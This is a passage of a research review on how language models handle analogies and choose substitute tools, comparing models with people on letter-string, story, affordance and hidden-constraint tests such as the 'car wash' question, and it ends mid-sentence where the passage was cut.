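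That study used 28 alphabets with 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters out of place, and others made of symbols such as punctuation marks. On the simplest problems, people did about equally well in every alphabet, while GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less accurate in the unfamiliar alphabets, especially those made of symbols. Averaged over all the alphabets, people solved 75% of these problems, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. The gap was much smaller on the hardest problems, where people solved 26% and GPT-4 20%.

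*Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024), a small study of letter-string analogies, also tested children. Several models did poorly on the altered versions compared with people.

Lewis and Mitchell altered the digit matrices in two ways. They replaced the digits with symbols (leaving out grids where the digits go up or down), or they put the blank in a random cell instead of the last one. These are the shares of correct answers:

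| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.5% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Symbols instead of digits | 70.4% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| Blank in a random cell | 77.1% | 48.0% | 47.7% |

GPT-4 correctly located the blank in all nine positions when asked, so it had not misread the altered grids. The symbols changed the grid's appearance far more than moving the blank did, yet they made hardly any difference, so simple reliance on familiar digits cannot explain the result. Perhaps a model can continue the pattern in reading order when the blank is at the end, but has to work backwards from later cells when it is elsewhere. The prompt asked for the answer alone, so the model could not write out its working.

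### The argument about counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, replied that shuffled alphabets test counting as well as analogy. In their view, a solver has to convert each letter to its position in the list, and language models count badly. They tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run computer code. Take this problem, in the same shuffled alphabet as before:

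q a h v → q a h m

k w b f → ?

Without being told to use code, GPT-4 wrote some to look up the letters' positions. It found that the last letter had moved two places along and correctly answered k w b t.

With code, GPT-4 solved 40 of 60 problems with one-letter steps and 30 of 60 with two-letter steps, roughly as many as people did. Without code, it did significantly worse. The results hardly changed when the problems used a newly invented alphabet, so it had probably not memorised the answers.

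Many of GPT-4's mistakes were also reasonable. In one problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver has to change h r q a j in the same way. The intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, which gives j r q a h. Swapping the second and fourth letters also fits the example and gives h a q r j. Of GPT-4's 50 errors, 23 (46%) followed a valid alternative rule like this one, similar to the 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data.

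Part of the improvement in this experiment may have come from written reasoning rather than counting. Webb and colleagues told the version of GPT-4 without code to give only the answer, while the version with code usually wrote out its reasoning at length.

Lewis and Mitchell also argue that solving b f z t → b f z n requires knowing only which letter comes next, not that b is the sixth letter. When they asked GPT-4 for the next letter in their altered alphabets, it was right every time, but it still failed many of the analogies. Difficulty with counting therefore seems a poor explanation for failures with one-letter steps. Code also helped little when the task was to repair a sequence. GPT-4 missed all 20 of these problems, although 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule.

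### Newer models on the shuffled alphabet

Both sides were arguing about models that are now several years old. Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave the shuffled-alphabet test from Webb and colleagues' reply to five recent models, with 600 problems for each step size:

| Model | One-letter steps | Two-letter steps |
|---|---|---|
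| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% |

People had averaged 51.5% on the two-letter problems in the earlier experiment, and four of the five models beat that.

On the main question, these results favour Webb and colleagues. A language model can learn a relation like "next in order" well enough to apply it in an order that contradicts almost all of its training text. Lewis and Mitchell were right about the models they tested, and GLM-5.3 still has the weakness they found. Reasoning before answering probably explains some of the progress. GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the one-letter problems at low effort, about ten percentage points fewer than at high effort.

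The evidence for the counting explanation is weaker. If counting were the main obstacle, two-letter steps should be much harder. They were for GLM-5.3, but Qwen3.8-27B lost less than two points. It struggled instead with repairing sequences, where it solved only 3% of the two-letter problems. Because Long and colleagues accepted only the intended answer, some of these failures may again reflect a valid alternative rule.

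Long and colleagues used a single shuffled alphabet, from a benchmark that had been online for more than two years, so the problems may have been in some models' training data. They don't report whether the models could run code. They also didn't test the models on matching problems in the ordinary alphabet, so their results don't show how much the shuffling lowered each model's performance.

### Stories with the same events and different causes

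Stories are closer to advice than letter or word analogies are, because they have characters, settings and causes. Researchers have mostly used the 1993 set by Gentner and colleagues, which includes the story of the hawk and the hunter. In another story from the set, a principal raises his own salary but says there is no money for the teachers, so a teacher sets fire to his office in revenge. The solver chooses between two stories about a sailor. In one, the captain announces his own holiday and makes the crew stay on board, so the sailor blows up the captain's cabin. In the other, the sailor tries to blow up the cabin out of impatience, and the captain then goes on holiday while the crew stay to repair the ship. The two versions share characters and most events, but unfair treatment causes the attack only in the first.

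Webb and colleagues presented 18 such stories, each with two near options, which have a similar cast to the original, and two far options, which have a different cast. GPT-3 chose the story with the right causes more often than chance for the near pairs, but not reliably for the far pairs. The students clearly did better, and 15 of the 54 made no mistakes. GPT-4 was almost perfect on the near pairs and answered 27 of 36 far questions correctly.

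Lewis and Mitchell repeated the far questions with GPT-4 and found that its accuracy depended on the order of the options. GPT-4 got all 18 right when the correct story came first but only 13 when that story came second. People scored 78% either way.

They also noticed that the correct story often follows the original sentence by sentence, while the wrong story does not. When they reworded the correct stories to remove this parallel, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86% to 72% and people's from 78% to 70%. There were only 18 stories, so GPT-4's larger drop could be due to chance.

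Inani, Kabra and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Understanding of Story-Based Analogies Using Large Language Models*, used BERT, an older language model, to turn each far story into a vector, then picked the option whose vector was closer to the original's. This crude method was right 78% of the time. A high score on the set is therefore weak evidence that a model has compared causes.

Inani and colleagues then asked four newer models each question 100 times, half with the correct story first. They also tried a two-step method in which the model first wrote hints for itself about the stories:

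| Solver | Asked directly | With its own hints |
|---|---|---|
| People, from Webb and colleagues' experiment | 84.7% | – |
| GPT-4o | 82.3% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1% | 74.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.4% | 91.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 65.3% | 74.7% |

The hints helped every model. In the published example, they include the fact that McGhee's attack in the wrong story is not a response to unfair treatment. This nearly reveals the answer, so the method resembles chain-of-thought prompting. The best models scored about as well as people, but different stories were difficult for them. Across the 18 stories, only GPT-4o-mini's results when asked directly clearly correlated with people's results (r = 0.53).

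### Misleading surface matches

In these versions of the 1993 test, the right and wrong options always have the same characters, so a preference for familiar characters neither helps nor misleads a solver. The mistake that matters for substitutes can occur only when the wrong option looks more like the original than the right one does, as fresh lemon juice looks more like bottled lemon juice than citric acid does.

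Analogical Reasoning on Narratives (ARN), a benchmark of 1,096 questions about short stories based on proverbs, includes this case. Each question has one correct and one wrong option, and either can resemble the original on the surface or not:

| Correct option | Wrong option | Effect of surface likeness |
|---|---|---|
| Looks similar | Looks different | Points to the right answer |
| Looks similar | Looks similar | Doesn't help |
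| Looks different | Looks different | Doesn't help |
| Looks different | Looks similar | Points to the wrong answer |

In an example of the last kind, the original and the wrong option are both about trouble at work, but one ends in reward and the other in rejection. The correct option is about a couple who reach their second anniversary after several hardships. Lewis and Mitchell report that people were substantially more accurate on the benchmark than any of the language models first tested on it, especially when the correct option was a far analogy.

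Khojasteh, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Structural Mapping with LLM-derived Abstractions for Analogical Reasoning in Narratives*, tried to improve on this by combining a language model with a mapping program descended from the structure-mapping engine. A language model, instead of a programmer, prepares the stories in two steps:

1. It breaks each story into short phrases that describe one event each, such as "Johnny had too many projects".
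2. It rewrites each event in more general terms. Johnny's projects become "tasks workload". The model can also label the event's role, in this case as a struggle, and its place in the plot.

The mapping program then compares the stories using vectors of these descriptions. It takes two events from one story (*a*₁ and *a*₂) and two from the other (*b*₁ and *b*₂) and scores the match by average cosine similarity:

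score = ½ [cos(*a*₁, *b*₁) + cos(*a*₂, *b*₂)]

The method starts from a high-scoring match, adds others without matching any event twice, and then sums the scores. It chooses the option with the highest total. The rewriting matters because "Johnny had too many projects" has little in common with a sentence about a break-up, but both can count as a struggle at the centre of the story.

Khojasteh and colleagues tested the method with two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. For comparison, they also gave the same models the event phrases and asked them to choose an option themselves. Guessing would get 50%:

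| Method | Qwen, near | Qwen, far | Llama, near | Llama, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model chooses directly | 52% | 52% | 76% | 42% |
| Model reasons in writing, then chooses | 79% | 42% | 75% | 41% |
| Program maps the original phrases | 67% | 24% | 66% | 20% |
| Program maps the general descriptions | 67% | 46% | 64% | 46% |
| Program maps descriptions and role labels | 63% | 47% | 62% | 45% |

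"Near" and "far" here describe the correct option. The far columns mix questions that have a misleading surface match with questions where neither option resembles the original, so they don't give a separate accuracy for misleading matches. Still, the program that mapped the original phrases chose the wrong story in 76% and 80% of the far questions, whereas random choice would be wrong in about 50%. Something must have biased the program towards the wrong story, most likely shared wording and settings.

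The general descriptions removed most of this effect with little loss of accuracy on the near analogies. But even the best version of the method got fewer than half of the far questions right, so the program was still not good at recognising structure.

Written reasoning didn't reliably help either. It raised Qwen's accuracy on near analogies by 27 points but lowered it on far ones by 10. Qwen's direct answers were close to guessing on both. When Qwen reasoned, it seems to have relied partly on surface likeness, which helps only when the things that look alike also share a structure.

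Both models are small, and larger ones may do much better. *Structural Ranking of the Cognitive Plausibility of Computational Models of Analogy* (Donvito and Lieto, 2026) reported that nobody had yet systematically tested systems as recent as GPT-5.2 on analogy and metaphor. Long and colleagues have since tested newer models on letter strings, but letter strings have no story characters or settings that could mislead a model.

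### From puzzles to advice

Strong models can apply a relation to unfamiliar material, which is the most useful result for substitution advice. When such a model recommends a bad replacement, it may have failed to use the right relation or lacked a fact it needed. A general inability to handle relations is an unlikely cause.

The puzzles make it easy to consider the right relation. A question such as "Which story is the better analogy?" is a cue to look past the characters, while somebody who asks what to use instead of lemon juice gives no such cue. Petersen, Stevenson and van der Plas point out in *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025) that the puzzles also supply the cases to compare, so the solver doesn't have to retrieve them.

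In an informal test by Webb and colleagues, GPT-3's answer to the puzzle about the tumour and the rays depended on the stories and hints it was given. Given only the puzzle, it suggested injecting a radiation source into the tumour. When it was first given the story of the general and the fortress, it proposed the better solution of converging rays. When two irrelevant stories accompanied the fortress story, it suggested the injection again, but a hint to consider the earlier stories led it back to converging rays. People show the same pattern. However, GPT-3 already had information about the original study, so this result is only suggestive.

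Advice also has a purpose, and that purpose determines which correspondences matter. Petersen and colleagues list purpose among the constraints on mapping described in the psychological literature. The story questions give no purpose beyond finding the better analogy. The scoring also doesn't account for the stakes of an error. A 3% error rate is excellent on letter strings but could be unacceptable in advice on home canning.

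Finally, the puzzles contain all the facts the solver needs. Webb and colleagues tried one problem, borrowed from a study of children, that left some out. The task was to move gumballs into a bowl that was out of reach, using things like a walking cane, a sheet of posterboard and a cardboard tube. A story about a genie moving jewels between two bottles suggested a solution. When asked to compare the two situations, GPT-3 identified all the major correspondences, but it lacked knowledge of what the objects could do, and its plans for moving the gumballs were mostly elaborate and mechanically nonsensical.

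## Experiments on choosing replacement objects

Solving the gumball problem requires knowing that a cane can push things and that posterboard can be rolled into a tube. Psychologists use the term *affordance* for an action that an object's physical properties make possible. Striking is an affordance of a saucepan with a heavy, flat base, even though people buy saucepans for cooking. A replacement can fill a missing tool's functional role only if it has the affordance that the role requires.

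Early programs that learned from word statistics were poor at recognising affordances. *Reasoning about Affordances* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) describes a study from 2000 in which people and one such program judged sentences about somebody drying his feet with a shirt or with glasses. People could tell that only the shirt would work, but the program could not. In 2022, other researchers gave similar sentences to newer models. GPT-3 could tell the difference to some extent, though less well than people, while BERT and RoBERTa could not.

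### Drawing a circle without a compass

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, turned this into a choice between objects. Each problem gives a goal but takes away the usual tool. To draw a circle without a compass, for example, the solver can pick one of these:

- a ruler, which belongs with a compass but cannot draw a circle (an *associated object*)
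- a teapot, which is unrelated to a compass but has a round base to trace
- a stove, which is irrelevant

As a check, Yiu and colleagues also asked which object goes best with the compass, where the right answer is the ruler. They tested 30 adults, 42 children aged three to seven, and five language models. The order of the options affected the models' answers, so each model saw every problem in all six orders. Guessing would get 33% on either question:

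| Solver | Which goes best with the tool? | Which would do the job? |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

*Imitation versus Innovation* (Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, gives another example. Somebody has to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. A plant pot would work, but the models tended to choose a coffee lid.

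Yiu and colleagues conclude that learning from large amounts of text may not be enough to find new uses for tools. The result for text-davinci-003 fits this conclusion well. The model chose the working object far less often than it would have by guessing, so it probably picked the wrong one by association.

GPT-4's scores are harder to explain by association. A model that always named the associated object would score 100% on the first question and 0% on the second. Both questions used the same objects, so to score 83.3% and 75.9%, GPT-4 must have changed its answer with the question in at least 59% of cases. Gjerde and colleagues also point out that GPT-4 scored 9.3 points below the children, who scored 10.5 points below the adults, yet Yiu and colleagues did not conclude that children struggle with the task.

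### Twenty missing tools

Gjerde and colleagues wrote 20 new problems of this kind and made them harder by adding a second associated object. In one, the solver has to take a hot cake out of the oven without oven mitts. The options are a beach towel, a saucepan lid, a chef's hat and a balloon. The towel works, while the lid and the hat are the objects associated with oven mitts.

The first experiment compared 100 people with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The models were told either to name an object and write nothing else, or to evaluate each object separately before choosing (a chain-of-thought prompt). People averaged about 86%. GPT-4o scored 85% with the chain-of-thought prompt, but without it scored 12 to 14 points lower than people. GPT-3.5 was far behind in every setting.

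The second experiment had 296 participants and added two Claude models. This time the models could explain their choice even without the reasoning prompt. Some participants chose from nine options, which were the working object, four associated objects and four irrelevant ones:

| Solver | Four options | Four options, reasoning prompt | Nine options |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.2% | – | 79.1% |
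| GPT-4o | 81.3% | 86.0% | 71.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.3% | 81.0% | 65.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.0% | 55.0% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 52.3% | 35.3% |

GPT-4o with the reasoning prompt was the only model whose score did not differ significantly from people's. Gjerde and colleagues did not try the reasoning prompt with nine options because the answers would have been too long.

A model could beat chance without knowing what any of the objects can do, by ruling out the options associated with the missing tool and guessing among the rest. This strategy would be right 50% of the time with four options and 20% with nine. The two older models scored close to 50% on the four-option version, but GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 scored much higher than the strategy would in both versions. Pairs of questions that differ in a single fact would be a stricter test.

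A perfect score may not be a fair target. For example, when the missing tool is a small pillow, the right answer is a roll of kitchen paper, but one of the objects labeled irrelevant is a book, and people sometimes rest their heads on books.

### The saucepan, the swimming cap and the wig

The models' written answers show more than the averages do. Gjerde and colleagues collected ten answers per problem from each GPT model with the reasoning prompt:

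| Task | Missing tool | Works | Associated objects | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammer a nail | Hammer | Saucepan | Screwdriver, saw | 30% | 80% |
| Carry water | Glass | Swimming cap | Plate, fork | 10% | 100% |
| Sweep the floor | Broom | Wig | Laundry detergent, bucket | 0% | 100% |
| Cut a cucumber into cubes | Kitchen knife | Ruler | Peeler, whisk | Very low | Very low |

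To replace the hammer, a solver has to notice that the saucepan is heavy and solid and has a flat surface to hit with. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers, rejecting the saucepan in one as a cooking utensil without a flat, heavy end and writing in another that its flat, sturdy base might drive a nail. It also suggested hitting the nail with the screwdriver. GPT-4o consistently looked for a flat surface that could deliver force, and wrote that a screwdriver handle could at best tap the nail lightly.

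GPT-3.5 rejected the swimming cap because its purpose is to keep water out. GPT-4o suggested turning the cap upside down to hold water, which works because a material that keeps water out also keeps it in. GPT-3.5 also objected that a wig is a hair accessory and not a cleaning tool, while GPT-4o noted that its strands could work a little like bristles. GPT-3.5's answers resemble functional fixedness in people, since they didn't go beyond each object's usual use.

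Both GPT models failed the cucumber problem, which 80% of people got right. They usually chose the peeler, with the caveat that it wasn't ideal, and their explanation was that a ruler isn't sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that people know from handling rulers and cucumbers that a thin, hard edge will go through soft food, and that this may be difficult to learn from text. In their first experiment, 65% of people reported solving the problems by picturing them.

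Suggesting a peeler instead of a knife for cutting cubes is a different mistake from suggesting a bucket as a broom. A peeler is kept in the same drawer as a knife and also cuts, so it shares part of the knife's function. But it only takes off thin strips, and cubes require cuts all the way through. Fresh lemon juice in a canning jar has a similar flaw, because it has the right general property but not the specific one the task needs.

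### Why the newer models' scores matter

Without the reasoning prompt, the score rose from 46.7% for GPT-3.5 to 81.3% for GPT-4o, and from 51.0% for the older Claude model to 75.3% for the newer one. If models only followed association, the newer ones should have done no better. They probably learned from more text, including more that mentions hammers and screwdrivers together. The object that works has no special link to the missing tool, so stronger associations would favour the wrong answers.

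The written answers suggest that the newer models were better at separating an object's properties from its usual use. The older models usually identified the properties that the job required, but often failed to recognize them in an object with a different everyday use.

Another possible explanation is that larger models memorise more, and their training text probably included more tips about unusual uses for household objects. Gjerde and colleagues wrote new problems, but they acknowledge that the general pattern of using a familiar object in an unfamiliar way was probably in the training data. A model's written reasons also may not describe how it reached its choice. The results therefore rule out the strong claim that models can only follow association, but association may still influence them. The extra wrong options lowered GPT-4o's score by about ten points and people's scores by nine.

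GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 are now old models. The newest chat models in the studies below, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, are no longer the latest either, so current models may score higher.

### CreativityBench

Qian, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *CreativityBench*, tested the same ability on a much larger scale and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Their benchmark rests on a database of 3,816 household objects, which GPT-5.2 described in four levels:

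object → parts → attributes → affordances

A key, for instance, has a tip, the tip is rigid and sharp, and a rigid, sharp tip can open a sealed box. Attributes include lasting properties such as shape and material, as well as temporary states. An empty vacuum-cleaner bag can store things, while a full one can serve as a cushion. The database contains about 26,000 parts and 157,000 affordances. It represents each affordance as

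f = (a, C_u, C_e, C_r)

where *a* is the action and the other terms are conditions for it to work. C_u is what the user must do to the object first, C_e is what the surroundings must provide, and C_r is what must be true of the thing the user acts on. To cut something with glass, a person may first have to break the glass (C_u), and the material must be softer than glass (C_r). Focusing light through glass requires a light source (C_e).

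Qian and colleagues built about 14,000 tasks by working backwards from the answers:

1. They sampled an affordance from the database as the intended answer, with a balance of common and rare uses.
2. GPT-5.2 wrote a first-person scenario that called for this use without revealing it.
3. A language model compared the intended answer with other parts of the same object and with other objects. It considered how accessible, safe and usual each option was and whether people would be willing to use it. Qian and colleagues discarded cases where another option was better or the choice was ambiguous.
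4. They added between 3 and 12 other objects to the scene.

The solver sees all the objects, with the attributes of every part, and has to name an object, a part and a way of using it. Qian and colleagues tested ten models from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families. They also gave 100 of the tasks to ten people with a background in science or engineering. These are some of the results:

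| Solver | Right object | Right object and part |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 62.5% | 25.9% |
| Llama-3-70B | 55.3% | 21.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 52.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35.5% | 16.7% |
| Average of ten models | 51.5% | 19.1% |
| People | 45.0% | 14.6% |

Requiring the right part as well as the right object lowered the models' score by an average of 63%. A judge model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, separately graded the models' explanations of the physical mechanism, but only when the object and part were right. These explanations averaged 3.0 out of 5 for correctness. Qian and colleagues conclude that models often pick a plausible object without identifying what makes it usable.

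### Would the other answers also work?

The ranking is a reason to doubt the answer key. Qwen3-32B, a fairly small model, came first, and people did worse than the average model. GPT-5.2 generated the database and the tasks, but when solving them, its answers matched the key only 18% of the time. Part of the reason is that building a task around a known answer is easier than finding the answer, but another part might be that many of the tasks have several good answers.

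Qian and colleagues attribute people's low scores to the effort of tracking many objects and attributes in text. When people compared their own answers with the key, they rated the key's justification 3.58 out of 5 for persuasiveness, which is decent but well short of agreement that the intended answer was clearly best.

The judge model also rated from 1 to 5 how feasible the models' proposed actions were, including those that did not match the key:

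| Model | Answer matches the key | Different object | Right object, different part |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4.39 | 4.30 | 3.72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 4.26 | 4.46 | 3.92 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.23 | 2.69 | 2.79 |
| Average of ten models | 3.59 | 3.08 | 2.99 |

GPT-5.2 chose a different object from the one in the answer key in 48% of the tasks, and these alternatives were almost as feasible as the suggestions that matched the key. GPT-5 Mini's alternatives were slightly more feasible. Qwen3-32B's alternatives were clearly worse, so counting them as errors seems fairer.

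A feasible action can still fail to achieve the goal, and when the judge model compared each alternative directly with the key's answer, it almost always chose the key's. But it was also given the justification for the key, which probably influenced its choices. In a further analysis, it attributed most failures to objects whose shape, material or mechanics did not suit the task, and classed fewer of the alternatives as workable but inferior. It was instructed to explain why the key was better, so this analysis was probably biased against the alternatives too. Establishing how many alternatives would work would require raters who did not know the key to judge each one.

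Requiring a model to identify the right part of an object may also be too strict a test of advice. Someone told that a key can open a taped box will probably use the key's tip without being told to. The 63% drop is therefore weak evidence that strong models recommend bad replacements, though it may reflect gaps in how they explain their recommendations.

Comparisons within the benchmark depend less on the answer key. The models did better on common uses than on rare ones, as one would expect if they learned affordances from how often people write about them. The answer key may also be less convincing for rare uses, because a more natural solution is more likely to exist. The models also did better when the other objects had affordances similar to those of the correct object, perhaps because several sharp objects in a scene suggest that the task involves cutting.

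In another version, the models had to request the objects' descriptions one at a time. GPT-5.2's score fell from 14.2% to 8.3% on a sample of the tasks, and it took only 2.6 turns on average before answering. When it chose the wrong object, it had usually never requested the right one's description. This version is closer to real advice, where nobody lists all the candidates and their properties.

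### Reasoning prompts

Written reasoning helped on the problems by Gjerde and colleagues, but by less than their first experiment suggested. That experiment compared written reasoning with none, because its standard prompt forbade any explanation. The second experiment allowed explanations in both conditions, and the reasoning prompt added about five points on average. In one of the largest gains, it raised Claude 3.5's score from 47.3% to 59.7% on problems that showed pictures of the objects instead of their names.

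Qian and colleagues found little benefit from having a model analyze the available tools before proposing a solution. They first tested GPT-4.1-mini on 100 tasks from MacGyver, a 2024 collection of everyday problems that require unusual uses of the things at hand. One is to explain how to get debris off the bottom of a deep pool with a short skimmer, a broken pool noodle, leaky goggles and long tongs. The model either answered directly or first listed the tools, their parts, their properties and what each part could do. GPT-5.2 graded the answers. Listing these details first raised feasibility from 3.44 to only 3.52 out of 5 and accuracy about physical properties from 3.44 to 3.54, and it made the solutions less creative.

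On CreativityBench, a similar prompt lowered GPT-5.2's score from 14.2% to 14.0%, and the largest gain for any model was about four points. Qian and colleagues think that models choose an object early and then use the reasoning steps to support that choice. An unreliable answer key would also hide an improvement, because a model that found a better solution than the intended one would get no credit.

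The two prompts also gave different instructions. The one from Gjerde and colleagues made the model evaluate every option before choosing, which works against committing to one early.

### Decoy tools

An associated object such as the ruler is a fairly easy decoy, since it lacks most of what a compass does. A tool of the right kind that lacks one crucial property is harder to reject. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *HumanoidToolBench*, built decoys like this for a humanoid robot:

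| Task | Suitable tool | Decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Push a ball that is out of reach | 50 cm stick | 30 cm stick of the same mass |
| Pull a ball closer | Hook | Straight stick of the same length and mass |
| Break ice blocks | Metal hammer | Light, flexible tool such as a fly swatter |

The programs that control these robots learned from human demonstrations and are not chat models. Jang and colleagues measured which object the robot touched first in simulated trials. Adding a decoy lowered the share of correct first contacts from 87.7% to 74.7% for the best program, FastWAM, and from 87.3% to 77.2% for GR00T N1.7. Some of the drop could come from having another object on the table.

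The decoys had less effect on the final result. FastWAM's success rate fell from 52.8% to 47.0%, and GR00T's rose slightly. Both programs lifted the right tool in about 84% of the trials with a decoy, so they must often have touched the wrong one first and then switched. A chat model gets no feedback from the objects it recommends, so it can correct a mistake only if the user notices and reports it.

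In *Beyond APIs*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested chat models on pictures of places such as workshops and kitchens. The scenes contained 8.6 tools on average, and the task required about three of them. The model had to name the right tools in a valid order. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 21.0%, the highest of the 13 models, and GPT-5.2 scored 10.7%. In 42% to 61% of the errors, depending on the model, a required tool was replaced with one from the scene that had a similar function, rather than one that merely belonged in the same room.

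Some of those near misses might work. The standard for checking the answer key was whether each tool was "essential and professional" for the task, and an amateur's workable choice could fail it. Gemini models helped to write and check the key, which may have given Gemini 3.1 Pro an advantage. A human annotator got 38% of the tasks right overall and 75% of those in highly familiar fields.

Image and video generators have trouble with tools that cannot do the task. In *TAILOR*, Li, Hong and colleagues (2026) asked them to show what happens when somebody attempts a task with the usual tool, an unusual tool that would work, or one that would not. When the prompt left the outcome open, human raters scored the accuracy of the interaction in the image generator Nano-Banana-2's output at 78% for usual tools, 55% for workable substitutes and 51% for impossible tools. In a typical failure, a sponge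 slices a carrot. The generator seems to have produced the usual result of cutting a carrot without accounting for whether a sponge could cause it.

Recognising a decoy requires knowing which property matters, and a robot can learn this by experiment. In *Creative Robot Tool Use by Counterfactual Reasoning*, Akbulut, Satheesh and colleagues (2026) start with a tool that works, such as a hockey stick for pulling an object closer. ChatGPT-5.2 suggests properties that might matter, including shaft length and blade angle. A program then changes one property at a time and repeats the task in a simulator. If the pull fails when the blade is straight, the angle matters. This is close to the comparison of interventions that defines a sound replacement, but in simulation.

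### What the scores leave out

Most of these tests measure whether a replacement does the job, with little regard for the conditions under which it is safe. A swimming cap can carry water to a plant, but if the water is for drinking, it matters what else has been in the cap. The problems by Gjerde and colleagues give full credit in both cases. They also depend mainly on properties such as weight, shape and stiffness, which people can see or feel and often write about. Acidity and toxicity are harder to notice, so a good score on problems about replacing a missing hammer is weak evidence of good advice on canning or cleaning products.

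CreativityBench uses safety as a criterion for selecting the intended answer, and its error analysis includes a category for risk of injury or damage. But its main score does not distinguish dangerous wrong answers from harmless ones. Because the benchmark tests for unusual uses, it may also reward suggestions, such as breaking glass to get a sharp edge, that a careful adviser would avoid when an ordinary tool is available.

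The single point awarded for the oven problem does not reflect how safe the advice was. Claude 3.5 chose the beach towel every time and recommended folding it in 14 of 15 answers. One thin layer may not protect the user's hands, but an answer that left out the folding would have received the same score. Claude 3 chose the saucepan lid in 14 of 15 answers and usually claimed that it would give a good grip on the hot cake. That advice could burn somebody, but it lowered Claude 3's score no more than suggesting a bucket for sweeping the floor did.

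## Tests that remove the hidden requirement

In February 2026, a Mastodon user asked four chatbots whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, saying that the goal was to wash the car. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, as Jo recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026). Walking is usually a good substitute for driving over that distance because the person arrives either way, but on this trip driving also gets the car to the car wash.

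A *hidden constraint* is an unstated fact that determines which action can achieve the goal. In this case, the car must be at the car wash. A short distance is a good reason to walk on most errands, but it doesn't remove this requirement.

Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models, then ran the question on 53 of them. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that 42 chose walking on the first try. When Opper asked each model ten times, five always chose driving, 15 sometimes did and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people who had to choose between the same two answers, only 71.5% chose driving.

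Most of the wrong answers recommended walking because 50 metres is a short distance and walking saves fuel. Some came close to stating that the car had to be at the car wash. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote that driving might make sense if the car had to go through the wash, but then chose walking. Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it, although the car would still be at home.

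In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, IBM researcher Chris Hay attributed the failures mostly to smaller models and to models with extended reasoning switched off. This fits Opper's results only partly, since Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small and older model, was right all ten times and GPT-5.2 never was. Marina Danilevsky, also at IBM, said in the same piece that the example no longer works because models have learned it from the web. But not all models have learned it, since 36 of 49 votes were for walking in Opper's *I want to wash my car*, a later poll of models. In a smaller Opper poll, 22 models chose walking and 12 chose driving. Both polls are undated, and they mix strong models with weak ones such as GPT-5.4 Mini.

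### Why "drive" is weak evidence

A model may answer "drive" because the car has to be there, because it knows the answer to a famous puzzle, or because it tends to recommend driving whatever the errand. In another Opper poll, Sonar Pro gave the right answer and named the "AI car wash test" in its explanation. In the February test, the related model Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. It made the same argument in all ten repeat runs but concluded each time that the user should walk.

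Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate these possibilities by asking about each situation twice. In the *active* version, the constraint applies. In the *removed* version, they change one fact so that it no longer does. For instance, the user now wants to buy a gift card at the car wash, so walking is fine. There are four possible pairs of answers:

| To wash the car | To buy a gift card | What the pair suggests |
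|---|---|---|
| Drive | Walk | The answer follows the constraint |
| Drive | Drive | The model applies a constraint that is absent |
| Walk | Walk | The model misses the constraint |
| Walk | Drive | The model has it backwards |

An ordinary test asks only the first question, so it gives the first two rows the same score.

Let *p*_A be how often a model chooses the constrained action (driving, in this example) in the active versions, and *p*_R how often it chooses the same action in the removed versions. *Selectivity* is the difference between them:

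S = p_A − p_R

It is 1 for a model that always follows the constraint and 0 for a model that ignores it, including one that always answers "drive". *Balanced accuracy* puts the same information on the scale of an ordinary test score by averaging the accuracy on the two versions:

B = ½ [p_A + (1 − p_R)] = (1 + S) / 2

Claude Opus 4.6 chose the constrained action in 100% of the trials where the constraint applied and in 18% of those where it did not:

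S = 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82

B = ½ (1.00 + 0.82) = 0.91

An ordinary test would therefore give it a perfect score, nine percentage points above its balanced accuracy. In general, the gap is

p_A − B = ½ [p_R − (1 − p_A)]

An ordinary test overstates the accuracy of any model that applies an absent constraint more often than it misses a real one. The overstatement is half the difference between those two error rates.

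### Changing the distance

In the first of three studies, Li and colleagues varied the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. They used seven open models, whose answer probabilities anyone can read directly, and calculated

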